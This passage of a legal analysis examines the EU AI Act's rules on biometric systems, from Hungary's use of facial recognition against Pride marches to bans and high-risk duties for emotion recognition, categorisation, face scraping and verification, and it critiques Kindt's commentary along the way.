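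On the other hand, the system analyses individual still images, and the Act's recitals describe retrospective identification as using material recorded before the system is used. A Commission spokesperson said legality would depend on whether police used live or retrospective recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. This approach seems better because Article 5(1)(h) bans a particular use of the technology. Police would probably breach it if they matched a face within minutes, during the march, but probably not if they did so the next day, though that could still violate data protection law or the right to assemble.

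The ban also applies only to scanning for law enforcement, and Hungary could argue that an infraction is not a crime. EDRi and its partners reply that European courts consider the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as how national law classifies it. They add that organising a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary, and that scanning for organisers captures everyone else too. If the ban applies, none of the exceptions could justify the scanning. Organising a banned assembly is not in Annex II and carries at most one year in prison.

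No court has decided these questions. Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with record attendance, and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union reported that the authorities fined no participants (TASZ, 2025). ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that observers saw facial recognition vans at Budapest Pride and at the Pride march in Pécs that October. These sightings do not show whether police matched anyone's face. Police questioned the organiser of the Pécs march, Géza Buzás-Hábel, as a criminal suspect. In January 2026 he and four organisations took his case to the European Court of Human Rights (ILGA-Europe, *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline*, 2026).

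Péter Magyar's party defeated Viktor Orbán's governing party in April 2026. Nine days later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law behind the Pride ban violated EU law. On 4 June, prosecutors dropped the charges against the organisers of both marches (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*). The 2026 Pride took place without restrictions (Robson, 2026, *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*).

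On 13 October Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026), but the facial recognition rules are in separate acts. In June the Hungarian Helsinki Committee had asked parliament to return automated matching to its earlier, narrower scope, in *A gyulekezesi joggal kapcsolatos jogszabaly modositasi javaslatok* (2026). Searches in December 2026 found no report that parliament had done so. Police may therefore still have the power to use facial recognition for every minor offence, even though the government no longer tries to stop Pride.

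### Whether the EU should have banned it completely

During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to prohibit live identification, while the Council supported the Commission's plan for a ban with exceptions, according to *Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in the context of law enforcement*. Kindt does not take a side in her 2025 article. Her 2020 call for "bans or moratoria" left room for strictly necessary uses, but this does not show that she approves of the exceptions the EU later adopted.

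EDRi thinks the Act permits far too much, because even a search for one suspect scans every passer-by, whatever the procedural safeguards. It also fears that the exceptions will legitimise a practice that no EU country had explicitly allowed when EDRi was writing in 2024. Austria's government likewise called the exceptions "too far-reaching". Giannini and Tas add that the word "targeted" is vague enough to include people whom police do not formally suspect of anything.

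The best reply is that the exceptions have no effect until a national parliament legislates. The Law Enforcement Directive did not expressly prohibit live recognition, so before the AI Act opponents had to argue that it was not strictly necessary. The police now need a specific law, which EDRi itself counts as an advantage. The reply is weaker in a country whose government controls parliament and wants the technology. Hungary passed its amendments in a day. The AI Act would limit what such a law could authorise, but someone would still have to enforce those limits.

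Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University in London, argued against a complete ban while the Act was still a proposal (Gikay, in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*). The abducted girl is probably the most persuasive case for his position, because a complete ban would stop police from using live facial recognition to search for her even if a judge found that nothing else would work in time.

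But a rare case in which live recognition would help does not establish that a country should build the system. Police would need cameras, software and trained staff in place beforehand, and a later government could use them for other purposes. Police would also have to show that officers with a photograph at the station exits could not find the girl just as well. The annual reports may provide little evidence on this, because the Act requires them to include the number and results of decisions on authorisation requests, but not how often police found the person they were looking for.

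## Emotion recognition, categorisation and other biometric systems

The AI Act's other biometric rules affect employers, schools, shops and software companies as well as the state. Kindt divides the systems they cover into those that Article 5 bans, those that are high-risk, and low-risk systems whose deployers only have to inform people. She expects most systems that are not banned to be high-risk. This is true of emotion recognition but often not of categorisation, because deployers of software that merely estimates someone's age or gender only have to inform people.

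Kindt says little in the article about where the high-risk class ends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued on 19 May, give many examples. They are not binding, but market surveillance authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but searches in December 2026 found none.

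### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Kindt mentions systems that analyse faces, eye and body movements, voices, or "inner biometrics" such as the electrical activity of the brain or heart. She points out that the same tool is high-risk when used elsewhere. A call centre, for example, may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but may use the same software on callers if it meets the rules for high-risk systems.

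The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) attribute the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education to the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. The Act's recitals also cite doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. But those doubts apply equally to customers, so only the imbalance of power can justify limiting the ban to work and education. Even this justification is incomplete, because someone facing a police officer is also in a weak position. The 2026 draft nevertheless treats police body cameras that look for signs of aggression as high-risk, not banned.

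The Guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, so the ban also protects job applicants, trainees and volunteers. A language-learning app that reads emotions is lawful if someone chooses to use it privately, but a school may not require its students to use it. The ban covers software that tracks students' eyes during an online exam only if it also infers emotions such as anxiety.

The exceptions are narrow. "Medical reasons" can cover a tool that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions, but not software that screens staff for burnout or depression. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer could monitor the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but could not then use the data to judge that person's performance. Systems that detect a driver's fatigue need no exception, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an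 emotion.

The ban refers only to systems that "infer emotions", which leaves open whether it also covers inferring intentions and whether it is limited to systems that use biometric data. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions and requires biometric data. The Guidelines apply both elements to the ban, and Kindt's heading for the prohibition likewise refers to emotions or intentions "based on biometric data".

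This interpretation widens the ban to cover intentions. The Guidelines would, for example, prohibit software that predicts from an employee's voice that she is about to resign. A company facing a large fine could argue that a court should not extend a prohibition beyond its text.

The interpretation narrows the ban by limiting the inputs it covers. The ban stops an employer from inferring anger from the rhythm of an employee's typing, but not from the words typed, although the employer learns much the same either way. The text-based system could still be high-risk under Annex III's separate entry on monitoring and evaluating workers, and the GDPR applies to both systems.

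### Categorisation by sensitive traits

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer any of these traits:

- race
- religion or philosophical beliefs
- political opinions
- membership of a trade union
- sexual orientation or sex life

The ban in Article 5 of the AI Act does not cover categorisation by health, age or gender. Under the 2026 draft, categorisation is high-risk if it infers a trait protected by Article 9 of the GDPR and Article 5 does not already ban it. Software that sorts patients by stage of disease from the way they walk is therefore high-risk, because it infers health. An age check at a cigarette machine and advertising based on a customer's apparent gender are not high-risk, because age and gender are not special categories under the GDPR, although Kindt names age alongside race and health as "sensitive" information.

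The ban also omits ethnic origin, and the draft gives airport cameras that sort passengers by ethnic origin as an example of a high-risk system. It is hard to see how software could infer ethnic origin from a face without coming close to inferring race. A provider relying on this example would take a considerable risk.

The ban also applies only to systems that categorise people individually. FPF gives demographic counting by age, gender or ethnicity as an example of group analysis outside the ban, but the Guidelines list it as individual categorisation. The Guidelines' classification fits the technology better if the software has to assess each face before counting the results.

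Kindt explains three exemptions. Under one of them, developers may label or filter lawfully acquired datasets, for example to check whether a set of training photographs contains enough people of each race. According to the Guidelines, the Act's data quality rules may require such labelling.

The exemption for law enforcement is less clear. Article 5(1)(g) exempts "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", and Kindt lists this separately from labelling and filtering datasets. On that reading, the exemption might let police infer religion from the faces in a crowd. The Guidelines give examples only from existing datasets, such as sorting seized images of child abuse by hair colour or scars to identify victims. The Guidelines' narrower reading seems better, because the broad one would allow police to do much of what the provision forbids. Kindt notes that police would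 still have to comply with the Law Enforcement Directive and that their system would probably be high-risk.

The last exemption covers features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Kindt's example is a shopping filter that analyses a customer's face or body to preview a product, provided the filter has no use apart from the sale. Such a filter falls outside the definition of biometric categorisation, so the duty to inform people about categorisation does not apply. A social network could not use this exemption to infer users' politics from their photographs and sell targeted advertising, because no technical reason makes that necessary.

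### Kindt's argument about discrimination

Kindt considers biometric technologies especially prone to discrimination because biometric data inherently contain information about matters such as race and health. The technologies can also reveal which places someone visits or whether they attended a political protest. She supports the argument with two older studies of software errors.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested facial recognition software from many developers. Kindt reports that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, with African people and women particularly affected.

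These figures are for software from 2019 or earlier, so a buyer cannot use them to judge how a product performs in December 2026. The buyer needs recent results for that product, broken down by group and measured in conditions like those in which it will be used.

The studies also support the ban on categorisation less directly than Kindt's article suggests. They measure errors, but Article 5(1)(g) would ban even software that inferred religion perfectly. Her better argument is that assigning people to sensitive categories itself reinforces discrimination, which remains true however accurate the software is. *Gender Shades* tested gender classification, which the Act doesn't ban and the 2026 draft doesn't class as high-risk. The NIST results concern recognition, so they are stronger evidence for accuracy requirements on identification systems than for the ban on categorisation.

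### Untargeted scraping of faces

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban applies to both companies and police. Kindt's article miscites the provision as Article 5(1)(d). It also describes the banned scraping as "(unauthorized)", but the provision contains no exception for authorised scraping.

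Her example is again Clearview AI. The Guidelines describe a similar, unnamed company that collects photographs from social media, converts the faces into mathematical representations and compares them with any picture a user uploads. A company cannot escape the ban by scraping one group of people after another until its database covers nearly everyone. The ban does not cover a search for one specific person, because that search is targeted.

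This rule comes closest of the Act's biometric rules to Kindt's 2020 demand that protection begin when someone builds a collection. The Guidelines say it is enough that a database *can* be used for facial recognition, but they exclude face databases used only to train or test AI models without identifying anyone. These two statements are hard to reconcile because a company could often use the same collection for recognition later.

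The ban doesn't cover voice recordings, or databases that a company built before February 2025 and no longer expands through such scraping. Data protection law still applies to them.

### High-risk systems and their duties

A system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under the biometric entries in Annex III, point 1, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by having a human review the results. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Emotion recognition systems will rarely qualify for this exemption, because their purpose is usually to evaluate individuals.

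Kindt summarises the main duties, which begin in December 2027. Providers must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life and use suitable data
- achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- keep technical documentation and enable automatic logging
- design the system so that people can oversee it
- run a quality management system and correct faults

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs. Two people must separately confirm a match from remote identification, whether the deployer is the police or a shop looking for known thieves.

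Providers of biometric systems may also need an outside body to assess their product before they sell it. Article 43 lets them assess it themselves only if they apply harmonised technical standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). If the others are still missing in December 2027, many biometric companies may need outside assessors.

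### Verification and active involvement

Annex III excludes biometric verification whose "sole purpose" is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Kindt says the GDPR remains the main law for such systems, although lawyers still dispute whether its Article 9 covers them. The Act's recitals justify the exclusion on the grounds that verification is likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights. But NIST's 2019 tests found large differences in error rates between demographic groups in one-to-one comparisons. The Act's accuracy rules for high-risk systems will not apply to a bank's login system, so customers affected by such errors will depend mainly on data protection and anti-discrimination law.

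The 2026 draft also excludes some systems that compare one person with many. By definition, remote identification happens without a person's "active involvement". According to the draft, a system that a football club uses to check every visitor against a blacklist at the entrance is not high-risk, because visitors step in front of the camera to get in. Cameras on the stadium's walls that identify people in the crowd are still high-risk. Merely telling people about the cameras does not make them actively involved.

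The Act's wording supports this test, and a visitor who has to face a camera at least knows that something is happening. But the club's system still identifies visitors in Kindt's sense. Although her 2020 article predates the draft, its reasons for treating identification as riskier than verification apply to this system too.

The draft is also hard to apply consistently. It says that an automated border gate performs remote identification if it compares the traveller's face with a criminal database as well as the passport. Yet the traveller steps in front of the camera just as the football supporter does. Perhaps the difference is that the traveller knowingly takes part only in the passport check, but the draft does not say so. The final guidelines should explain the difference, because it determines whether many access systems are high-risk.

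### A city council and the fundamental rights impact assessment

Kindt gives the example of a city council that installs a remote identification system in public places for public security. If the council searches live images on behalf of the police, or has police powers itself, the ban on live identification for law enforcement may apply. If it instead acts on its own behalf, to find people it has barred from municipal buildings for attacking staff, the system is high-risk and the council must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using it.

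Under Article 27, the council must describe:

1. how it will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect
4. which specific harms they face
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what the council will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The third answer must include everyone who crosses the square, not just the people on the list. A wrongly matched resident might be questioned or kept out of the town hall, so the council should explain who checks each match and where the resident can complain. The council then notifies the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results. As Kindt says, this assessment complements the one that data protection law requires.

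Kindt wrongly lists safety components of critical infrastructure among the systems that require the assessment, an area Article 27 expressly excludes. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy other high-risk systems from Annex III. It also covers anyone using AI to assess creditworthiness or to set prices for life or health insurance.

A private shop running the same cameras as the council would therefore usually not be bound by Article 27, even though a false match could humiliate a customer just as much. Article 27 also does not require the council to get the authority's approval or to show that no less intrusive measure would work. For that, the council still needs the data protection assessment and the fundamental rights test that Kindt has long advocated.

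The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, wanted stricter rules. FPF notes that in 2021 they called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public places. Such a ban would have covered both the council and the shop.

### The duty to inform people

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation that the system is operating. Kindt adds that they must do so clearly and no later than the first exposure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* explains that an earlier draft of those guidelines also covered the analysis of recordings after the event. Systems that the law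 permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt from the duty, subject to safeguards.

This duty to inform can apply together with the high-risk rules, as RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* makes clear. Kindt discusses it under the heading of low-risk systems, which could suggest that it replaces those rules. Emotion recognition on customers is subject to both the duty and the high-risk rules, while age estimation is usually subject only to the duty. Article 50(3) doesn't mention remote identification, so the council's duty to tell people about its cameras comes mainly from the GDPR.

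| Use | Class under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre infers employees' anger from their voices | Banned | It infers emotions at work without a medical or safety reason |
| The same call centre infers callers' anger | High-risk, with a duty to inform | The ban covers only work and education |
| A clinic sorts patients by disease from the way they walk | High-risk, with a duty to inform | Health is a special category of data, but not on the list of banned traits |
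| A cigarette machine estimates a customer's age from their face | Duty to inform only | Age is not a special category of data |
| A council searches a public square for people barred from its buildings | High-risk | It identifies people without their active involvement, but not for law enforcement |
| A bank checks a customer's face at login | Not high-risk | It only verifies a claimed identity, so the GDPR is the main law |
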